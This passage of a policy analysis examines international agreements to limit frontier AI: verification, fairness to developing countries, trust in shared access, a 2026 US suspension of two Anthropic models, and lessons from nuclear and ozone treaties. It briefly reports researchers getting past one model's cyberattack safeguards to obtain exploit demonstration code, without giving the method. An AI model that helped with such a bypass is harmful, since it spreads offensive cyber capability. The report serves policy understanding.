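Sceptics are right to expect the United States to refuse an agreement if China could catch up during a pause before anyone noticed it was cheating. To judge that, officials would have to estimate the American lead, how much China learns from American models, how quickly its supply of chips is growing, and how small a hidden data centre their intelligence agencies could find. A one-year lead would favour an agreement if the agencies could detect cheating within three months, but a four-month lead would not if detection took six.

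Even then, a leader that expected to win safely might prefer to race, but its rival could make racing less attractive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines an American breakthrough while the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues, and the two countries agree that China may verify that American AI is advancing slowly. The United States accepts most of the monitoring because China has few chips to monitor. This is only a scenario, and a threat of war could easily lead to war. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that open conflict would make even basic diplomacy infeasible and could increase the pressure to build more advanced AI.

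Whether each country can detect the other's hidden computing clusters is probably the easiest of these facts to test before anyone accepts a cap. Each could hide a 1-megawatt cluster and invite the other to find it, and both would learn more than they could from another estimate of the lead. But their intelligence agencies might refuse, because a successful search would reveal their search methods.

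## The view that an agreement must not lock in today's leaders

A compute cap would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and China to give up its chance of gaining one. Most other countries have neither, and many of their governments worry that a limit on AI would keep them behind for good. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised this concern at the UN Security Council in September 2026. He took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He also argued that a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage the risks of uncontrolled AI, because everyone would bear them (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality*, 2026).

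This view rests on fairness. A country that agrees not to build what others already have gives up its chance of catching up. The others become safer and keep what they have, so they owe it something in return. On the first of the four views, members give a country whatever it takes to get its signature. On the view in this section, they owe it access to AI even if it would have signed for less.

### How an equal limit can have unequal effects

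A limit can apply to everyone and still favour the leaders. Scher and colleagues propose the same training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for all members, but members could also keep using today's AI, much of which took more compute than that to train. American companies could go on running those models, while an Indian company could not train an equivalent by the same methods.

Better methods would narrow the gap, but the same draft would restrict research, partly to prevent this kind of progress. Those restrictions may matter more than the ceiling to a country that is behind, because they could make the gap permanent.

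India would have more reason to object than most countries. According to PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a summary from the prime minister's website, India's public AI programme had 38,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI) in February 2026 and expected 24,000 more within six months. If those 38,000 chips all matched Nvidia's H100 and worked together, a generous assumption, they would reach the ceiling in about 18 hours and ten times the ceiling in about eight days. The ceiling would therefore forbid training runs that India may already be able to carry out, while in most low-income countries it would forbid only what nobody there could do soon.

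Safety standards can have a similar effect. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, warned in its leaders' 2025 statement on AI against standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. Google can easily afford a $1 million safety test, but that expense could put a start-up in Nairobi out of business.

### Income, the means to build, and a vote

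Governments that are behind in AI make three demands, and often fail to distinguish them in speeches. They want a share of the income from AI, either as money or as cheap access to finished systems. They want the means to build their own AI, including chips, data, electricity, trained people and rules that permit it. They also want a vote on those rules.

Most offers would satisfy some of these demands and leave others unmet.

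| Offer | Income or access | Means to build | Vote on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of AI companies' profits | Yes | Only if the money is enough for chips and training | No |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Yes, through affordable AI in local languages | Partly, through education and infrastructure | Depends on who runs it |
| MAGIC, the single international laboratory | Yes, through a share of the results | No, because only the laboratory may develop advanced AI | Yes |
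| Scher and colleagues' draft | Some, through infrastructure for permitted uses | Only up to the ceiling | No, because the United States and China can amend it alone |

Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that the United States promised India continued access to AI in 2026, after restrictions involving Anthropic's models. The promise lets India keep using the models, but it gives India no vote on the next restriction and doesn't help Indian companies build a replacement.

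A state can also have a vote on a treaty's text without having one on later decisions under the treaty. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules for AI. A conference that let every state help draft a treaty would meet that demand, but it would not give Barbados a say when members later decided whether to raise a cap. Those later decisions might matter more.

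### What governments have asked for

The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China at the UN, makes all three demands but emphasizes the means to build. In January 2026 it argued that AI's benefits depend on rules that let developing countries establish and expand their own AI. In May it said developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" and objected to measures that restrict the flow of technology. That objection also suits China, which faces American chip controls. By July the Group of 77 was predicting that the next divide would be over the capacity to develop, govern and adapt AI. It asked for voluntary financing to build that capacity, a much weaker claim than a right to a share of AI profits.

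The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) goes further on technology, calling for African control over the continent's AI at every stage. It supports technology transfer, the disclosure of source code and keeping data in Africa. Source code alone would not give African developers a frontier model, because they would also need its parameters and enough chips to run it. The council also wants a stronger African role in setting global norms and an African fund to pay for infrastructure and start-ups.

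India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN in September 2026 that each nation has a right to develop its own models. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already listed national sovereignty among five principles for AI, according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). But India also joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, which suggests it sees American chips and partners as part of building its own AI.

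Brazil focuses more on income and votes. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) quotes President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's complaint that a few conglomerates take Brazilians' data without returning equivalent value and income. *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*, ANBA's report on the same summit, describes his argument that no other forum can replace the UN, because every country belongs to it.

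The Democratic Republic of Congo objects to both poor access and a lack of influence. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be mere users of technology designed elsewhere, or receive norms they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The country's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, and South Africa made a similar connection. Minerals may give both countries more bargaining power than an appeal to fairness would, if buyers cannot easily buy them elsewhere.

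Fairer terms are unlikely to win over other governments. Nigeria told the UN that it refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. A government that thinks others exaggerate the danger might accept the money and the vote and still oppose a cap.

The countries demanding fair terms have also said little about what restraint they would accept in return. MK (2026) points out in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that the declaration BRICS leaders made in New Delhi in September 2026 called for access and safety but put no restraint on frontier development.

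### The Oxford framework and the risk of dependence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to combine fair access with safety in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. The framework has three parts: redistributing the economic gains from AI, transferring technology and building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

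Suppose Kenya wanted AI to fight crop diseases. Redistribution could pay for the computing. Technology transfer could give Kenyan engineers the model and teach them to adapt it. Non-proliferation could mean removing from the model anything that would help someone create a new disease. But knowledge of how a plant disease spreads is useful both for fighting diseases and for creating them, so somebody has to decide how much to remove.

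A vote on the rules could determine how much the three parts are worth, though it is not one of them. If the leading states alone decided what was dangerous, they could withhold commercially valuable technology and call it a safety measure. If every recipient could veto those decisions, dangerous capabilities might spread. A panel with members from both groups could decide disputed cases, but the leading states would have to trust it with technical details they would rather keep secret.

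Two members of the Oxford team, Wiaterek and Snoeij, had already criticized the idea of sharing AI's benefits in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). They warn that "sharing" may resemble dependence. They compare it to foreign aid, which major powers use to win influence, and think it could give the United States and China still more control. A country that builds its health service around a donated model, for example, will find it hard to vote against the donor. They also find the record of earlier efforts to share benefits discouraging. Agreements on genetic resources have seldom brought poorer countries the promised share of the resulting medical products, and most of these countries still lag in using space technology despite the UN's call for space to benefit everyone.

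They also criticise how companies made the profits. If a company used Brazilian data without paying for it, a later donation to Brazil does not correct that, and the remedy would be to pay for the data. The South Centre is a research organisation of developing countries. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes treating training data as a sovereign resource, so that countries control how others use it and benefit from that use.

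Brazil would have a stronger claim to payment for its data than to charity, but paying for data might not help the poorest countries much. The Group of 77 complains that developers train AI mostly on data from a limited number of languages. If companies paid in proportion to the data they used, most of the money would go to the countries where people speak those languages, many of which are rich. A fund that paid every country according to its population would help Ethiopia far more, even though the payments wouldn't depend on who supplied the data.

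Few countries could avoid dependence by building all of their AI at home. Drawing on India and the United Arab Emirates, Joshi (2026) argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on the United States or China. A country could run an open model on rented chips, keep its own data and train only small systems for local languages. The country would then be harder to cut off, and most of these measures would be compatible with a cap. So for many governments, the freedom to train a frontier model is worth less than they suggest in speeches, although giving it up would still weaken their position in later negotiations.

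### Whether unfair terms lead to refusal

Countries often accept terms that they consider unfair. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, required developing countries to protect patents, including those on medicines. Many of them had opposed it, but WTO membership required accepting it, and they joined. As members, they then worked to loosen it, and in 2001 they won a declaration confirming that governments could license the production of drugs without the patent holder's consent.

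There is little evidence so far on AI itself. Brazil went to the New Delhi summit in February 2026 to defend a central role for the UN. Dias recounts that the final declaration did not mention the UN and that Lula endorsed it anyway, reportedly with reluctance. But the declaration was not binding, so Brazil gave up very little by endorsing it.

Refusing to sign can also get a country better terms. Suppose an unfair treaty is worth 2 to a country, staying out is worth 1 and a fair treaty would be worth 4. If the terms are final, the country should sign. If its refusal might lead the members to offer the fair treaty instead, it should refuse when the chance of that is above one in three. A country such as Zambia has almost no chance of changing the terms alone, but a hundred countries acting together might change them. This gives the Group of 77 and the African Union a practical reason to agree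 a common position. The leading states could try to break up such a bloc by making separate offers to its larger members, such as an offer of chips to India.

A country that signs only because staying out is worse may also leave when its alternatives improve. In the same example, if a rival organisation offered AI access that made staying out worth 2.5, the country would leave the unfair treaty but stay in the fair one. This could happen in practice. The Indonesian news agency ANTARA reports that Indonesia has helped to found the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, hoping to shape the rules as well as consume the technology. If an agreement had to be renewed after five years, as Finke proposes, countries would decide on a fixed date whether to remain in it.

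Resentful members could also weaken an agreement without breaking it. A cap would depend on customs officers in many countries to stop smuggled chips, and on governments to report suspicious data centres. A government that considers the cap unfair may do only what inspectors can check. The leading states might not mind this much from a country with few chips, but they would mind if it had a major port.

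### The objection that not everyone can safely build

The strongest safety argument against equal rights to build is that every additional developer adds to the danger. Suppose each country with frontier AI has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a global disaster. The yearly risk is about 4 per cent with two such countries and about 33 per cent with twenty. An agreement that gave other countries a right to catch up with the leaders could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

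Not all leading states have made this argument. At the Security Council, France came closest by warning that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in cyberwarfare, biology and chemistry that can be used for harm, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But President Emmanuel Macron also wants every region to have its own computing power and language models, Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. China has publicly sided with developing countries. In 2025 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to protect their right to develop AI "on an equal footing", China Daily reports.

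The American government objects instead to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. These objections are reasons to refuse other countries a vote, whether or not those countries build AI, and they would also rule out most caps, however fair the terms.

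Countries can have equal rights under an agreement without having a right to match the leaders. If every country may build up to the same safe ceiling, more builders add little risk. The conflict is over models above the ceiling, which the leaders already have. The leaders could answer much of the charge of unfairness by shutting those models down or putting them under joint control, but the United States has shown no sign of accepting either. Leaving the models with two governments is also dangerous. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named the concentration of power as a major threat alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

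A time limit would make the leaders' advantage easier to accept. MK argues that India should support a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the frontier companies, so long as it does not become a way for American and Chinese companies to keep their lead. At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban should provoke much less argument about fairness, because Pakistan and India could still build whatever else they liked. But it would not stop a company from losing control of its own system.

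## Whether promised benefits can be believed and shared safely

A country that gives up building frontier AI in exchange for using someone else's has to trust the supplier to keep the service running, and the supplier has to trust the country not to misuse it. It is hard to give both sides that assurance. If the supplier can switch off access, it can stop misuse quickly, but the country takes a risk by running its hospitals or power grid on the service. If the supplier hands over technology it can't take back, the country can rely on it, but dangerous capabilities may spread and the country may become a stronger rival.

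Five of the inducements described earlier illustrate this trade-off. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that the leading state provides the inducements.

| Benefit | How easily the giver can withdraw it | How far it spreads dangerous capability | How much power it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Easily for future payments, not at all for money already paid | Little, unless it pays for chips | Little, unless the sums are very large |
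| Monitored access to a model | Within hours | Little, while the monitoring works | Very little |
| Compute hosted abroad, which the receiver rents remotely | Within hours | Some, because the receiver could train its own models | Some, while access lasts |
| Model weights | Not at all | A great deal, because the receiver can remove safeguards and thieves can copy the files | A great deal, if the model is near the frontier |
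| Decision rights | Only by breaking or leaving the agreement | Little, though voters may need to see technical secrets | A great deal |

Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Compute would get different ratings if the giver shipped the chips to the receiver, because the giver could not recall them. It could still refuse to supply spare parts or the next generation of chips. Weights also go out of date, so a giver that withholds later versions keeps some influence.

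Cash paid in advance comes closest to escaping the dilemma, because the receiver keeps it and the money is not dangerous in itself. But the receiver could take the money and keep racing to develop AI.

The table also shows why benefit sharing and power sharing are hard to separate. Monitored access is clearly benefit sharing, and a vote on when companies may release frontier models is clearly power sharing. Sharing a model's weights can be either, depending on what the receiver can then do that the giver cannot prevent. If the United States gave Ghana the weights of a model that reads X-rays, patients would benefit and the balance of power would stay the same. If it gave China the weights of its best programming model, Chinese engineers could use them for cyberattacks or to speed up their own AI research.

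A reliable supply of AI gives the receiving country power, because a country that cannot lose its supply is free to vote against its supplier. A supplier that makes a benefit more dependable therefore gives up some influence, even if the benefit is only a medical model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could withdraw access to AI models. On 9 June the American company Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

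On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

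The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept very little dangerous capability out of foreign hands.

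The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for foreigners from every country. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

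According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision beforehand and did not need to. He said the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The US government therefore cut off its allies' access by sending one letter to one company, without a new law or a vote.

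On 26 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed an approved list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

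Foreign users had to wait for those two parties to agree, and some waited much longer than 18 days. During the suspension, a few early testers, such as the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version of Mythos while ENISA had no access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*).

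### How allies responded

Allied leaders mostly objected to being treated like everyone else. The European Commission accepted that powerful AI might justify security measures but argued that these should not discriminate against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada put more blame on overreliance than on Washington. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to lift the controls.

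The G7, seven wealthy democracies, met in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports. He asked for access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. The leaders also discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

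Europe's next move suggests that Macron's warning was too strong. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain club, in late June. Fable 5 was still unavailable at the time. Distrust of the United States did not keep them out, probably because they needed its chips and had no better supplier. But Pax Silica did not require them to stop building their own AI, and a treaty that did would take much more trust.

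Britain lost access again in the autumn. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British government testers until it was sure that the American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. One of America's closest allies had still lost and regained access twice in four months.

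Whether a country should rely on American AI depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do. Suppose an American model is worth 10 a year to a country's hospitals, a sudden cut-off would cost them 30, and a home-grown model that nobody can switch off is worth 6. The American model is better if the yearly chance of a cut-off is below about 13 per cent. If the June suspension raised a government's estimate of that chance from 5 to 20 per cent, the hospitals should switch to the home-grown one.

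They could also keep a home-grown or open model as a backup. If that cost 1 a year and reduced the damage from a cut-off to 10, the American model would be the better choice as long as the chance of a cut-off was below 30 per cent. Carney's advice to diversify is therefore compatible with continuing to buy from the United States.

### The commitment problem

The suspension involved allies and lasted less than three weeks. A frontier AI agreement would need rivals to keep promises for years, while one of them may be getting much stronger. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot assure the other that it will keep its promise once it is stronger. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses the idea to explain why a declining state may attack even when a peaceful settlement would suit both sides better, because it expects its rival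 to demand new terms later.

In Stafford and Trager's model, cash payments often fail to stop a rival from racing because the country paying may later have less reason to pay. Suppose the United States offers a rival 5 a year to stop racing. The rival needs at least 4 to accept, and by racing it could do the United States 8 a year of damage, so both sides gain from the deal today. But if after five years of American progress the rival could do only 2 a year of damage, the United States would then pay no more than 2. The rival can predict this, so it races now, even though both governments sincerely wanted the deal.

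An American president who promises access in good faith cannot guarantee what the next one will do, and a government may withdraw access for reasons it considers fair. The official reason for withdrawing access in June was a security flaw. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the move as a further attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Foreign customers lost access without being able to tell which explanation was right.

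Concern for reputation makes promises somewhat more believable. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who warns that acting alone may increase American influence in the short term but lead allies to rely on the United States less. That risk gives a leading country good reason to keep its promises as long as it expects to need allies, but less reason if it expects AI to make it overwhelmingly strong.

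The receiver can have a commitment problem as well. Before it gets a model's weights, it may promise never to remove the safeguards or let its army use the model. Once the receiver has the weights, the giver can no longer enforce that promise by threatening to take them back. Sharing weights instead of monitored access therefore means that the giver has to trust the receiver, rather than the other way round.

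### Ways to make promises harder to break

Governments can divide a large exchange into small steps. For example, China could put a few of its largest computing clusters under inspection, the United States could open one class of models to Chinese hospitals, and each could wait for the other to act before going further. A side that broke off would get only a small advantage and lose the benefits of all the later steps.

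This works for chips and money, which governments can divide as finely as they like. It works badly if one step is worth more than all the others combined, as a breakthrough in AI that speeds up research might be. A sequence with a fixed end can also unravel, as those cash payments do, because each side expects the other to cheat on the last step. Stafford and Trager's exchange of knowledge for restraint avoids this because it has no fixed end date.

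Escrow means giving something valuable to a neutral third party, which releases it when agreed conditions are met. For example, Switzerland could hold an encrypted copy of a model that India's public services depend on, and release it to India if the United States cut off access without a valid reason. The United States would then have less reason to cut off access, because it would lose control of the model.

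The neutral party would have to decide what counts as a valid reason. In June it would have had to judge a security flaw from a letter without specifics, while millions of users waited. India would also need enough chips to run the model, and the copy would go out of date unless the United States kept replacing it. Theft is probably the most serious objection. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, who says AI companies could not stop an adversary country from stealing their models. A vault in a third country would need better security than the companies have.

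Joint control could be built into the chips themselves. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that Aarne and Petrie study could in principle require approval from more than one government before a data centre starts or stops a certain kind of work. If both governments must approve for the chips to run, either can shut them down, and the receiver is no safer than before. If both must approve a shutdown, the receiver can rely on the chips, but it could also block an emergency shutdown during a cyberattack. A panel of three governments that decided by majority would avoid both problems, though the leader could be outvoted.

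Whoever has the building can also override the panel by cutting the power or seizing the chips. American companies design most of the chips, so China would have to check them for backdoors. Letting engineers from both sides inspect the design would make joint control more convincing, but it would also reveal some of the secrets that the United States uses export controls to protect.

Shared ownership gives the receiver a stake in the company or laboratory that makes the AI. It would get a share of the profits and perhaps a seat on the board, and would keep these even if prices changed. But the laboratory's host government can stop it from serving a foreign owner. Iran learned this from Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France in which it acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in the 1970s. The two countries disputed the contract after Iran's 1979 revolution, and Iran never received enriched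 uranium from the plant. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason for enriching uranium at home.

A laboratory would be harder for any one host government to seize if it were spread over several countries, for example with the chips in Canada, the weights divided between Japan and France, and staff from many countries. It would also be slower and more expensive to run, and each additional site would give thieves another target. The leading state would have to share the most valuable part of its lead, so the arrangement would amount to power sharing.

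### Evidence from civilian nuclear aid

If the giver cannot take a technology back, the receiver need not fear losing it, but sharing it may spread the means to make weapons. Nuclear power provides the best historical evidence. Since the 1950s, governments have supplied one another with reactors, materials and training for peaceful purposes, partly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In his 2009 article *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann statistically analyses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He finds that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to obtain the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raises the risk. India, one of the article's case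 studies, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The increase starts from a very low level. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, despite those 2,000 agreements. If, for illustration, a country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme were 1 in 1,000, tripling it would raise it to only 3 in 1,000. Over 30 years, though, the total risk would rise from about 3 per cent to almost 9 per cent, and one more nuclear state can change the security of a whole region.

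In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined whether aid is safer when an international agency provides it. They used data on how much help each state received from the International Atomic Energy Agency with the nuclear fuel cycle, the production and processing of reactor fuel. States that received this help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This raises a concern for proposals such as the Frontier AI Collaborative, because the risk remained even though the agency providing the help also inspects its members' nuclear sites.

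Governments already interested in a bomb may have sought more civilian help, and neither study can fully rule out this reverse explanation. The type of help also seems to matter. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) finds that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, such as help with enriching uranium. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Miller argues that a civilian programme makes a secret military one easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

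These findings are compatible if civilian help makes weapons easier to build, while continued dependence on foreign suppliers makes governments less willing to build them. That would be a reason to share AI through a service that the supplier can monitor and withdraw, rather than hand over everything at once.

Some kinds of AI sharing are safer than sharing nuclear technology, and others are more dangerous. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and block suspicious requests, which no reactor supplier could do once it had trained another country's physicists. Model weights, however, are much easier to spread than enrichment plants because copying them costs almost nothing. A country that receives a reactor still needs years to make a bomb, which gives other governments time to notice and apply pressure, but it could use the weights of a model capable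 of cyberattacks the day it received them.

The nuclear studies also measure only whether governments sought or acquired weapons, so they cannot show how often criminals or terrorists would misuse shared AI. Much of the relevant knowledge about AI is already public, so training Kenyan programmers probably adds less danger than training nuclear scientists did in 1960.

### Whether middle powers should bargain or build

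Governments outside the United States and China disagree about how to respond to unreliable access to AI. Some want to secure access by controlling something the United States needs, while others want to build their own AI.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) argues that a middle power's right choice depends on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the ability and a strong reason to restrict its best systems. A middle power would then benefit most from controlling a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. Winter-Levy considers chokepoints valuable in almost every future. The Netherlands has one in ASML, whose chipmaking machines no other company can match.

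The German Marshall Fund also thinks allies have bargaining power, because an export-control system for frontier AI can work only if the countries that supply chips and equipment take part. It proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become crises. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls rather than simply have them imposed.

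In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Caffarra (2026) rejects one version of this strategy, in which American companies supply the models and Europe offers its factories and industrial data. Caffarra argues that once a manufacturer has built a foreign model into all its operations, it can no longer leave, so the supplier can change the terms whatever the contract says. This is the same commitment problem, with a company as the stronger side. Caffarra cites the precedent of Europe's dependence on American app stores and search engines, where many businesses expected fair treatment from the companies that ran them.

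That objection applies much more to some bargaining chips than to others. A German factory that shares its methods cannot take them back, so it has less to offer in the next negotiation. ASML can sell a machine this year and still refuse to service it or to sell another next year. Using this chokepoint would still hurt the Netherlands, which would lose sales and might face retaliation. The machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage over the Dutch. A threat to stop supplies is therefore most believable when several supplier countries make it together and over something important, such as a complete loss of access.

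Building AI at home would make a country less vulnerable, but few countries can afford to match the most advanced systems. According to Nolan, the European Commission's plans call for investing about €422 billion ($490 billion) in chips, data centres and software over ten years, and the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. That is about $49 billion a year, compared with the roughly $720 billion estimated earlier for the United States. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

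Several countries could achieve more together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nolan cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries combined. Pooling all of it would give them roughly as large a share as China, whose best models are only slightly behind the American ones. In practice they could pool much less, because American companies own some of it, and governments would argue over where to put the data centres and who could use them first.

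Countries may not need the best AI models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race, and recommends smaller, more efficient systems. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and that American export controls cannot restrict them. A country that downloaded an open Chinese model would still depend on China for the next version, but nobody could switch off the copy it had. This approach is weakest in cybersecurity, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that a weaker one misses.

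For most middle powers, the sensible policy is probably to buy the best model available, keep an open one ready to replace it, and hold on to any chokepoint they have. That would also affect which agreements they sign. A country with a good backup can risk accepting access that the United States might withdraw, because losing it would do less damage. But it would also need that access less, so the United States would have to offer it something more.

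## What brought states into earlier treaties, payment or exclusion

Over the past 60 years, governments have had to decide whether to accept limits on refrigerants, nuclear weapons, poison gas, carbon emissions, seabed mining and the handling of dangerous viruses. Those that accepted them usually did so in return for something that other countries controlled, as they would under most proposals for AI.

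| Treaty | What members had to do | What they received | What outsiders lost | Who joined, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Halve their use of ozone-destroying chemicals by 1998, and later end it; developing countries had ten more years | $160 million for developing countries in 1991–93, rising to $965 million in 2024–26 | Trade in the chemicals with members | 163 by 1997, and eventually every country |
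| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors | Civilian nuclear technology and, for some, a superpower's protection | Nuclear fuel and reactors, especially after 1974 | More than 190 countries, but not India, Pakistan or Israel |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Destroy stockpiles and open chemical plants to inspectors | Help with peaceful chemistry | Trade in some chemicals | 87 by April 1997, 193 now |
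| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Industrial countries cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average; others had no limit | Emission permits and credits to sell | Access to carbon trading | In force in 2005, without the United States |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Choose a target and report on it | A promised $100 billion a year for developing countries | Almost nothing | In force within 11 months; about 195 members at its peak |
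| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | Share seabed-mining sites, technology and revenue (loosened in 1994) | Rights over coastal waters and a share of mining revenue | Recognised title to mine the deep seabed | 60 by 1993, almost all developing countries; about 170 now |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Share samples of dangerous pathogens; supply vaccines to poorer countries | Early access to samples, or to vaccines | Undecided at adoption | Needs 60 ratifications |

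### Ozone: a small payment and a trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in fridges, aerosols and electronics. They also destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American equipment worth more than $128 billion relied on CFCs in 1987, and industry argued there were no affordable substitutes.

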